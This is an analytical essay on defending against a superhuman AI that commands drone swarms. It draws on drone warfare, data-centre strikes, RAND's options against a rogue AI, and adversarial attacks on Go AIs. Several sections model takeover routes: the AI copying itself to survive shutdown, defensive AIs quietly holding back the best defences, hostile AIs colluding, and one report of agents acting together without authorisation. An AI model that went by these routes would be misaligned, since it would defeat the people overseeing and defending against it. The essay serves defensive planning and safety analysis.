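Kallenborn (2020) argues in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* that armed, fully autonomous swarms are weapons of mass destruction because they could kill very large numbers of people and can't adequately distinguish civilians from soldiers. Most of today's massed drones would not qualify, since people still control them.

Whether mass drone attacks count as attacks with weapons of mass destruction depends partly on the definition. One study found 20 definitions in use within the US government alone. Some list types of weapon, usually nuclear, biological and chemical, which leaves no clear way to add a new one. Others are based on a weapon's effects, and could include the airliners hijacked on 11 September 2001. The definition affects what the Outer Space Treaty and the Seabed Treaty prohibit, because both ban placing weapons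 of mass destruction in certain places but neither defines the term. Governments may also be more willing to intervene in a war if one side uses such weapons.

In a shorter version of the argument for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Kallenborn writes that these swarms can exceed any threshold for mass casualties. Rifles could too, if enough people fired them, but autonomous weapons don't need all those people, as Russell had argued. Kallenborn's point about the difficulty of telling civilians from soldiers may not hold for a superhuman AI, which might write much better recognition software. Its swarm would then be more dangerous, even though it fit his definition less well.

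In a talk introduced by START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, Kallenborn compares the potential of drone swarms to that of chemical weapons, non-contagious biological weapons and possibly small nuclear weapons. He expects swarms to be very effective against unprotected people but poor at deterring a major power, because there are many more ways to stop a drone than a nuclear missile.

Choussat (2026) disagrees about deterrence and thinks weak states will want such drones as a substitute for nuclear weapons. He argues a drone needs much less skill to kill indiscriminately than to fight on a battlefield, where it has to recognise its own side and see through camouflage. In the attack he imagines, most of the harm comes after the first day, because drones remain in the city and residents can't leave their barricades or be reached by relief workers. He thinks defences could protect particular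 places but would struggle to cover a whole city.

Some readers of his essay objected that anyone who wanted to kill indiscriminately already had cheaper ways to do it. Others doubted that terrorists could get large numbers of drones past border controls and air defences, or do the engineering in secret, since good software takes many rounds of testing. One thought that a weak state was more likely to keep the drones as a threat than to use them, and that mobilising industry to build so many would be hard to hide.

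Doubts about engineering don't apply to a superhuman AI, but doubts about transport and secrecy do, unless people have already given it the drones. The point about cheaper methods weakens the case that drones are the main danger, and it fits the scenario in AI 2027, where biological weapons cause most of the deaths.

### Killing people and cutting off their supplies

To kill most of a population, an attacker has to keep reaching people who scatter and take shelter. Anthony Aguirre, one of Russell's co-authors, has estimated that AI could bring the cost of each death in war below $400, according to Founders Pledge. At the rate of deaths per attack that the governor reported in Kherson, attacks costing only $20 each would come to more than $9,000 per death. Even if an AI made each attack 100 times as deadly, it would need about 19 billion attacks to kill half the world's population. Denain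 and Rivière think the world would struggle to make even a billion drones a year by the end of 2030.

Some drones can attack more than once, and an AI could concentrate its attack on one country, so these numbers give little reason to think any particular city would be safe. They do suggest that drones would have great difficulty killing most of humanity by attacking people directly.

Disabling the services that keep people alive takes far fewer weapons than killing them directly. In September 2019, 18 drones and seven cruise missiles halved Saudi Arabia's oil output, according to Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind*. The country restored production within weeks, but its repair crews were not under continual attack.

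Water is probably the most urgent need. Aid agencies plan for at least 15 litres per person per day, so a city of a million people needs 15,000 tonnes a day, or 750 lorry loads of 20 tonnes each. Nearly all of it therefore has to come through pipes. The city's food might weigh 600 tonnes a day, or 30 lorry loads. Defenders who can't protect every street could still keep most people alive by protecting the waterworks, its power supply and a road or two. Nets over 10 km of road, 10 m wide, would cover 0.1 km², a thousandth of a 100 km² city.

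Essential services are therefore easier to attack than a whole population, but also easier to defend. A country with 200 essential sites could give each its own point defence with far fewer teams than it would need to cover all its land. Some drones would still get through, so the speed of repairs matters too. Once losses and repairs balance,

sites out of action = sites hit per week × weeks to repair each one.

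If drones disabled four sites a week and each repair took ten weeks, 40 of the 200 would be out of action at any time. With enough spare transformers and trained crews, repairs might take two weeks, and only eight would be out. The crews also need protection. A man in the Dnipropetrovsk region told the Commission that if anyone was seen making repairs, drones came within 15 to 20 minutes. Without repairs, all 200 sites would be out of action in less than a year.

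## Striking factories, launch sites and data centres

Point defences and repair crews deal with drones that are already on their way. Defenders could also attack the factories that make the drones, the sites that launch them and the computers that direct them. Air forces have often attacked factories and launch sites, with mixed results. Nobody has had to bomb the computers running a hostile AI, but Iran has attacked data centres.

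### V-1 launch sites

Before the first V-1 flew, Germany built about a hundred elaborate launch sites in northern France, which the Allies called "ski sites". Allied bombers wrecked most of them by the spring of 1944. This probably delayed the V-1, but Germany responded by switching to simpler "modified" sites, which crews could put up quickly and hide among farm buildings.

Operation Crossbow, the campaign against the V-weapons, took many sorties for each site it severely damaged. In eight days of operations from 19 June 1944, the US Eighth Air Force flew 2,149 heavy-bomber sorties against V-weapon sites and dropped 5,524 tons of bombs, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history. Bad weather severely hampered these attacks. The Ninth Air Force did better with smaller bombers, but its 1,500 sorties severely damaged only six sites, or perhaps nine, according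 to the same history, which is 170 to 250 sorties per site.

According to a US Air Force history published by the U.S. Department of Defense, some people thought Crossbow wasted aircraft and crews that could have been bombing Germany, and others suspected the V-weapons were a hoax meant to divert those bombers. The launches from France ended only when Allied troops overran the sites.

### The Alabuga drone factory

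Russia makes many of its Gerans at Alabuga, an industrial zone near the city of Yelabuga. The plant is about 1,200 km from Ukraine, and Ukrainian drones have attacked it several times, including on 23 April 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Strike Drones Hit Shahed Kamikaze Drone Plant in Yelabuga*. Euromaidan Press' *Russia built a drone empire* reports that one attack started large fires, but also that the plant had recently added a production wing. In early 2026, bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine destroys key Russian drone factory* called the site "untouched". Drones had hit the zone by then, but the main production lines may have escaped damage.

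The strikes had no visible effect on output. The original plan was for 6,000 drones a year. By February 2026 Russia could make hundreds of Geran-2s a day, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's drone pipeline* (2026). Even 200 a day would be 73,000 a year, about 12 times the plan, though Alabuga isn't the only factory making them. The Kyiv Independent (2026) reports that satellite images show a dormitory that will hold over 40,000 workers when finished. Output might have grown faster without the attacks, but nobody outside Russia can measure that.

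Ukraine's problem is partly that its long-range drones carry little explosive. If each carries 50 kg, Ukraine would need more than 36,000 of them to deliver the weight of bombs that the Ninth Air Force dropped in June 1944. Drones are far more accurate than the bombers of 1944, so hitting a particular building takes much less explosive. But a small warhead may wreck a few machines and leave the rest of a factory working.

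### Iran's launchers

The United States and Israel had much heavier weapons and could return to the same target day after day. Israel said its strikes since June 2025 had destroyed about 200 Iranian missile launchers and disabled dozens more, together roughly half the total, according to Kurdistan24's *Israeli Strikes Halve Iran's Ballistic Missile Launchers* (2026). Later estimates were higher but did not rise steadily.

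| Date in 2026 | Source of estimate | Launchers out of action |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Israel | About two-thirds |
| 15 March | Israel | 70% |
| Early April | Israel | 75–80% |
| Early April | United States | About 50% |

The first figure had barely changed after a week of intensive strikes, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran's missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026). The second comes from CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. The April figures differ because Israel counted launchers trapped in bombed tunnels as lost and the United States did not, according to Israel Hayom's *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact* (2026). Iran was digging out its tunnels, so the American method better indicates what Iran could use a few months later. Both air forces evidently thought the tunnels mattered, because they began bombing the entrances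 and the bulldozers.

Less is known about drones. In late March, American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's drone capability, according to Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*. Israel Hayom cites an American estimate that about half survived. Yet Iran's drone launches had fallen by up to 95% within two weeks, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

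If half the drones survived and launches fell by 90%, launches per surviving drone fell by 80%, so destruction explains only part of the decline. Iran seems to have been saving drones, and the strikes had also disrupted its command. The Soufan Center (2026) notes that the American officials who sounded most optimistic were citing launches rather than the amount destroyed. An AI could also hold drones back, and defenders who counted only launches might think they had nearly won.

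Iran's factories may have suffered more than its launchers. In May, Admiral Cooper told American lawmakers that the campaign had damaged or destroyed over 85% of Iran's missile, drone and naval industry, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. Cooper was assessing a campaign he commanded, and his figure does not separate damage from destruction. Still, factories are large and can't move, so the contrast with Alabuga is plausible. It suggests that heavy, repeated bombing can cripple a drone industry if the attacker controls the sky.

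### Drones that left from lorries

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases in Operation Spiderweb, using 117 FPV drones by its own account. Its agents had hidden the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, which ordinary lorries carried close to the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One base was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and around ten of those were destroyed.

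Russia could not have bombed the launch sites in time, because each existed for only a few minutes. Searching lorries or finding the workshop where agents loaded them would have been more useful than air strikes. Launching from lorries also gets around the short range of FPV drones.

However, Ukraine needed about a year and a half to prepare this one raid. If each lorry carried 25 drones, an AI that wanted to launch 100,000 at once would need 4,000 lorries in the right places, with unsuspecting drivers or none at all. These would be much harder to hide than a handful. The AI could instead use the method for a small first strike on radars and air-defence batteries, then launch the rest of its drones from sites no longer at much risk of attack.

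### What an AI commander runs on

An AI needs chips to run on, electricity and cooling for the chips, and communications links to its forces. At present the largest collections of chips are easy to find. The research organisation Epoch AI locates data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, big AI sites are recognisable by their cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations. The table shows the five largest by power in Epoch AI's *Data centers*, as of late November 2026. It gives their computing capacity in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

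| Site | Power for computers, MW | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus (Meta) | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 636 | 769,000 |

These are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Colossus 2 at only 946 MW earlier that month. All five sites are in the United States, which has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that five American companies owned 71% of the world total at the end of 2025. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes most of the chips, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Destroying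 its factories would make chips very hard to replace, but those already installed would keep working for years.

The top five sites have roughly 13% of the world's AI computing power, a smaller share than the table suggests. They have 28% of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch tracks, and Epoch estimates that those 99 hold about 45% of the world's AI computing power. Epoch's range for that estimate is 30–78%, so the top five's share could be anywhere from 8% to 22%.

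Data centres are also fragile. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three of Amazon's cloud data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The attack shut down two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from fire-fighting did further damage. A few cheap drones can put a data centre out of action, but this stops only the programs that have no copy elsewhere. Banks and payment services were among those affected, according to Kahn (2026) in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*.

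### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might use the threat of such attacks to deter anyone from building a superhuman AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A state close to building a superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it could either lose control of the AI or use it against them. The paper concludes that the rivals will disable the project rather than wait. They could begin with covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. A state that expected this would have much less reason to start the project.

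*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees an advantage in such deterrence because it would slow both sides down. But it questions how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be to hackers, and notes that AI-driven surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly difficult. If hacking and covert sabotage both became impossible, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A nuclear power might be willing to corrupt another's training run but not to bomb its territory.

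States would also need to know when to act. Satellites can show that a data centre exists, but not what is running inside it. Epoch says that companies often keep secret who rents which site. Because of where chips are now located, China could threaten far more of the world's computing power than the United States could.

RAND's Frelinger and Mueller propose almost the opposite approach, a more resilient AI industry. Their strategy would make foreign sabotage less tempting without trying to win the AI race or limit its pace. But resilience could also make a hostile AI inside that industry harder to shut down, unless its operators could still cut the power in a way the AI couldn't block.

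### RAND's last resorts

If deterrence failed and the AI spread around the world, governments would have few good options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone.

| Option | What it requires | What the AI might keep | Cost to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | About 150 nuclear explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Shielded machines and backups | Loss of power and communications, perhaps nuclear war |
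| Internet shutdown | Control of most major networks, or of the address system | Private cables, satellites and its own routes | Disruption of finance, utilities, public safety and armed forces |
| AI tools | Software that can beat the AI on machines it has taken over | Machines it has secured | Lost computing power and perhaps a second AI out of control |

A nuclear weapon that explodes above the atmosphere produces a pulse of up to 50,000 volts per metre on the ground. This would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to destroy small electronics. But the pulse is that strong only over a fairly small area, and a windowless building with metal walls cuts it to a tenth. Data centres often have thick walls, while power lines run in the open for hundreds of kilometres and pick up much more energy, so the pulse might harm people more than the AI. Drones that need no radio are also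 fairly easy to shield, so an AI might keep much of its force while the defenders lost their radars and telephones. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of an attack on them.

Vermeer considers shutting down the internet's domain name system, which turns names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. If all of them shut down, most lookups would probably fail within about a day, once stored copies expired. People would lose most of the internet, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically cutting the network would be harder still, since it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, though the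 AI might need far less capacity than people do. A shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

The third option could use "digital vermin", which would copy themselves onto infected machines and use up the computing power, or "hunter/killer" programs, which would find the AI and delete it. Vermeer considers both relatively more promising but highly speculative. The hunter/killer programs could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find machines wherever it could, but restrictions that kept the programs obedient might also make them too weak to defeat it.

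Vermeer concludes that existing tools probably wouldn't work against an AI that had already spread worldwide. He left out bombing power stations and data centres because it would be hard to do everywhere at once, but he says that if the target were known, cutting power to a cluster of data centres would probably be better than an electromagnetic pulse. His pessimism therefore applies mainly to an AI running on many computers in unknown locations. Defenders could use cheaper and more reliable methods against one that still depended on a few known sites.

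### Why losing its data centres might not stop the AI

Today's leading models already run in several data centres, and a rogue AI would try to copy itself to more, as Vox points out in an article on Vermeer's work. It might not need many chips. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and Karnofsky assumed that one copy of a human-level AI needs 10¹⁴, so each chip could run about 20 copies. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million H100 equivalents. If humans destroyed 99.9% of them,

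17,100 chips × 20 copies per chip ≈ 340,000 copies

could still run. Cotra's central estimate would reduce this to about 34,000, and limits on memory could reduce it much further. A superhuman AI might also need far more computing power than a human-level one. But at Colossus 2's power use per chip, 17,100 chips would draw only about 14 MW, and Epoch admits that it often misses sites below 100 MW.

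Shutting down every data centre would not stop drones already in the air. A Shahed-type drone takes more than eight hours to fly 1,500 km, and small models on board could guide it to its target. Drones in storage could also be programmed to launch on set dates. The attack would gradually become less dangerous, however, because the AI could no longer redesign the drones or replan the raids once the defenders had changed their tactics. Disabling the AI would therefore help most in a long war and do little to stop the first night's raids.

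If the AI ran in a nuclear-armed country whose leaders thought it was loyal, other governments would have to persuade those leaders to shut it down or risk nuclear war by attacking. In the AI Futures Project's second scenario, more than a dozen governments use the escaped AI. Officials might hesitate to shut down even a data centre in their own country if it also served hospitals and banks, but they could send engineers to disconnect the power instead of bombing it.

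### The cost of waiting

Strikes on factories can be useful even if they only partly succeed. If defenders destroy 90% of an AI's drone factories, they cut its output by about 90%. But if they destroy 90% of the copies of the AI itself, the remaining 10% might be able to direct the same force and make new copies. If defenders had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each copy, independently of the others, their chance of destroying all of 100 copies would be about 0.6%.

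| Separate copies | Chance of destroying all of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 60% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |

If an AI spread from one hiding place to 50 before anyone reacted, the defenders would probably fail instead of almost certainly succeeding. In practice, the chances of finding each hiding place aren't independent, since finding one might reveal how to find the rest, or one mistake might cause the defenders to miss them all.

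Delay also reduces the value of bombing factories, though more slowly. If a hidden factory makes 1,000 drones a day, destroying it after 30 days leaves at most 30,000 drones, while destroying it after 300 days leaves up to 300,000. Israel had a similar worry about Iran before the June 2025 war, when it estimated that Iran could have 8,000 to 10,000 ballistic missiles within two to three years, enough to overwhelm missile defences.

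Computing power accumulates too. According to Stanford HAI, the world total has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, destroying half the chips would set the total back only about seven months, and destroying 90% would set it back about two years. Better software could let the AI do more with the remaining chips than it could have done with the same computing power earlier.

A government that acts early has to act on weak evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, in which players had to advise an American president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They first had to work out what the attack meant for national security, and a real AI could use that time to spread. Waiting is especially dangerous during a gradual handover of control to AI, because people rely on it for more of their electricity,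 medicine and defence each month. A government could act on less certain evidence if it had already agreed with other countries who would cut the power to which sites, and had practised running essential services without them.

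## Whether AI on the defenders' side would close the gap

Human officers wouldn't have to outthink a superhuman AI alone if they had powerful AI of their own. Amodei and Buterin agree that people could hardly defend themselves if one side's AI were far ahead of everyone else's. They disagree about how good the defenders' AI would have to be, and some of Buterin's critics doubt that such AI would be on the defenders' side.

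### How good the second-best AI has to be

Amodei argues that countering drones with drones, and hackers with better security, "will only be possible with comparably powerful AI". Without an AI as clever as the attacker's, running in as many copies, defenders couldn't match the attacker's drones in quality or number. Their success therefore depends on the balance of power in AI, which he worries may not last, because each generation of AI can help to build the next and the leader may pull further ahead. He isn't confident in nuclear weapons either, although a country can threaten to use them without any AI, because a powerful AI might find missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons or hack the satellites that detect launches.

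Buterin argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the second-strongest AI doesn't have to win to deter an attack, as long as it makes partial failure likely enough. He reasons that if the strongest AI in AI 2027 could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

His main example is biological weapons. He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease fourfold, instant testing threefold and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by

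4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. None of these measures requires the defenders to be cleverer than whoever designed the disease.

He mentions drones only in passing. He thinks mosquito-sized killer drones couldn't produce a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend against them. But the arithmetic of disease doesn't apply to drones. An epidemic dies out once each patient infects fewer than one other person, so a good enough defence stops it completely. A defence that cut the number of drones getting through by a factor of 18 wouldn't stop them all, and an attacker could restore the original number by sending 18 times as many.

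Buterin's argument depends on three conditions:

1. Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, including defences against drones, and the attacking AI doesn't control them all.
2. The attacking AI can't hack every country's or city's defences at once.
3. It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to work on defences.

He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, because governments might all come to depend on one supplier. He says he is more optimistic about the second than most security experts, because developers with AI that is good at finding bugs can fix them before releasing the software. He adds that if 100 million copies of a superintelligent AI couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes. For the third, he wants people to have AI that runs on their own devices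 and warns them of manipulation. It might be enough to give this AI to the politicians, officials and programmers who make the decisions.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would build such defences in time. In the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, he asks why nobody had an AI ready to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. Ukraine's experience partly supports him. The country built most of its drone defences after the attacks began, and it could do so because the first attacks didn't decide the war.

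### Whose side the defenders' AI would be on

A deeper objection, from another reply in the same comments, is that the best AIs in AI 2027 belong to a single coalition and would also design the defensive technology. If a particular defence could stop the takeover, these AIs could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. Hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would all train their AIs on similar data with similar methods.

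Kokotajlo thinks the AIs could do this without arousing much suspicion. They could make a show of funding many defensive projects but leave out the ones that would work, and people would disagree about whether the omissions were sinister. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *The Industrial Explosion*, suggests that a developer could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defences and separately asking human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had left out, that would be some evidence that the AI was holding back, and the developer could train it to stop. Davidson doubts that a company would make this much effort.

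People could check drone defences more easily than most inventions. They know about interceptors, guns, nets and radar, and they can fire an interceptor at a fast target to see whether it hits. That test wouldn't reveal a hidden instruction in the interceptor's software to stop working on the day of the attack, but nets don't carry this risk because they have no software. An AI that withheld help would do the most harm where defenders need something that nobody has invented, such as a cheap way to protect a whole city from thousands of small drones.

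The commenters also disagree about whether several hostile AIs would cooperate. Lukas Finnveden expects that, if no superintelligence were loyal to people, the disloyal ones would join forces to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF replies that one of them might do better by siding with people. It might get 80% of all the resources humanity could ever reach in space, instead of a third in a three-way split with other AIs. If both alliances were equally likely to win, the human offer would be worth more as long as the chance that people kept their promise was at least

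(1/3) ÷ 0.8 ≈ 42%

of the chance that the other AIs kept theirs. Finnveden accepts that collusion isn't certain, but he thinks people are unlikely to make such a large offer credibly. Thane Ruthenis objects that people couldn't enforce the deal, and that the AI could corrupt any tool it gave them to check its honesty. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents from one developer did act together without authorisation, though this is weak evidence about how rival superintelligences would behave.

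### What a four-month lag means

The closest evidence on the size of the gap is how far today's second-best AIs trail the best. Epoch AI compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. They trailed by 8 points on Epoch's index of overall ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Open models suit the local defences that Buterin wants, because a city could run one on its own computers without depending on a distant company.

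How far open-weight models lag behind the frontier depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly. For hacking, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. But The Decoder reports that when British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, it trailed the best American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking and couldn't complete the hardest levels of a test based on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. A model that is only a few months behind on average can still be unable to do the specific task it is needed for.

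A lag in months is also a poor guide to fighting strength. If the lag made the attacker's drones twice as lethal, defenders would need 41% more drones under Lanchester's square law and twice as many under the linear law. Nobody knows whether a four-month lag would double lethality or barely change it. If AI progress became ten times faster, four months would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate. Followers can also catch up partly by training on the leaders' outputs, but a hostile AI would have no reason to share its outputs. But the defenders might have far more chips than an escaped AI and could use them to run more copies of a slightly weaker model.

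Kokotajlo and Davidson disagree about how much a lead would matter. Kokotajlo fears that loyal AIs six months behind would lose, because the stronger AI would think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more hopeful if several companies were within three months of the best, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Davidson replies that a six-month delay seems fine, because an AI takeover and the construction of physical defences would both take years. His argument is strongest if the attacker has to build factories first, and weaker if it can capture existing drones, which an AI that was better at hacking might do within days.

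### When more investment helps the defence

The balance between attack and defence may also change as both sides improve. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe (2019) modelled ground invasions and attacks on software. In each case, growing investment by both sides favoured the attacker at first and the defender later.

A simple example shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has 20 dangerous bugs, each side has the same chance p of finding any one of them, and the defender fixes those it finds. The attacker can then use an average of

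20 × p × (1 − p)

bugs.

| Each side's chance of finding a bug | Bugs the attacker can use | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 85% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 18% |

At first, better tools help the attacker because the defender still misses most of the bugs the attacker finds. Later, the defender has fixed nearly all the bugs, so being cleverer gives the attacker much less. If the defender finds 99% of the bugs, even an attacker that finds every one can use only 0.2 bugs on average. This supports Buterin's optimism about software security in the long run, but the defenders would first have to survive the stage shown in the middle of the table. They would also have to install the fixes, which can take years on military equipment.

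More radars and microphones can fill gaps in detection, just as a large enough army can fill gaps along a border. Adding interceptors is different, because attacking drones can all converge on one place. If 100 drones attack a town that can stop ten, 90 get through, and doubling both forces raises that number to 180. More investment would shift this balance towards the defence only if it bought something besides numbers, such as interceptors fast enough to help defend neighbouring towns.

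### Weaker players who beat stronger ones

The best evidence that a weaker side can beat a superhuman AI comes from the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes a program trained to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. It won over 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, though it was trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Most amateurs could beat the program. It won by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, and KataGo didn't notice when the ring was about to be captured. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help.

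The weakness was hard to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already trained it on examples of the trick, and it never lost to the original attacker after that. With some further training, the attacker won up to 92% of games again. The second defence put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and repair, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing power beat the repaired version in 81% of games. The third was a Go program with a different type of neural network, which also fell for the ring trick.

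More search helped against some attacks. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, that new attacker's success rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo searched eight times as many positions per move. Another version of the trick still won 42% of games at a much higher level of search.

Winning a war this way would be much harder. The attackers in these experiments could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, but an army can't replay a war until it finds a trick that works. If the hostile AI had escaped from a company, the company might still have an old copy to practise on, though the AI might have changed since. One blunder can also lose a game of Go, but an AI that lost 1,000 drones to a trick could study what happened and send the next 1,000 differently. If defenders needed a trick to work ten times in a row, and each attempt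 had an independent 97% chance of working, they would succeed 74% of the time. If the AI's adjustments cut the chance per attempt to 56%, they would succeed only 0.3% of the time.

The Go results may even be worse for defenders. An automated gun runs fixed software, and many guns may run the same version. An AI that captured one could test it repeatedly, as Wang and colleagues tested KataGo, until it found a flight path or paint pattern that kept the gun from firing.

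A weaker player can also win with a head start. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the AI KataGo 2–1 after receiving two extra stones, worth about 18.5 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had suggested a human might need six. Shin had studied KataGo for months. Korea JoongAng Daily's *'Shin-telligence' beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how, in the second game, he played a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications.

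The match is weak evidence that more material can make up for less skill, which would help defenders with most of the world's factories, because it lasted only three games. A player with a 25% chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 16% of the time, and Shin wasn't confident that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones. KataGo also won the first game, although evaluations like its own put the chance of losing at 99% for a player giving that handicap.

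### Automated air defence

Defenders can benefit from automation without a superhuman AI. In the Lincoln Laboratory simulation, an ordinary algorithm for assigning targets produced most of the improvement. Ukraine already uses software to track drones by their sound, and some of its interceptor drones steer themselves on the final approach to their targets. Sky Sentinel, a Ukrainian gun turret unveiled in 2025, finds, follows and aims at drones by itself. Its developers said a prototype had shot down several Shaheds, but they were raising money to build more turrets.

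Human approval can reduce how many drones a gun turret stops. Suppose a turret has a range of 1.5 km and needs five seconds per drone, and an operator takes another five seconds to approve each shot.

| Drone | Time in range | Stopped without approval | Stopped with approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propeller, 180 km/h | 30 seconds | 6 | 3 |
| Jet, 500 km/h | 11 seconds | 2 | 1 |

The delay halves what the gun can do. Operators can avoid most of it by approving targets before they come into range, or by letting the gun fire at anything that enters a certain area during a raid. The second method works only if friendly aircraft stay out of the area, as Hill's fighters had to once the guns moved to the coast in 1944. If 100 drones arrived within a minute and each needed a separate five-second decision, nine operators would have to work at once.

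Simple software in a gun can't plot with other AIs, which partly answers the worry about whose side the defenders' AI would be on. But a hostile AI could still hack the software, and removing the operator would remove someone who might notice the attack. Using different software in different regions, as Buterin's first condition suggests, would limit how many guns one attack could disable, but each region would have its own software to test and repair.
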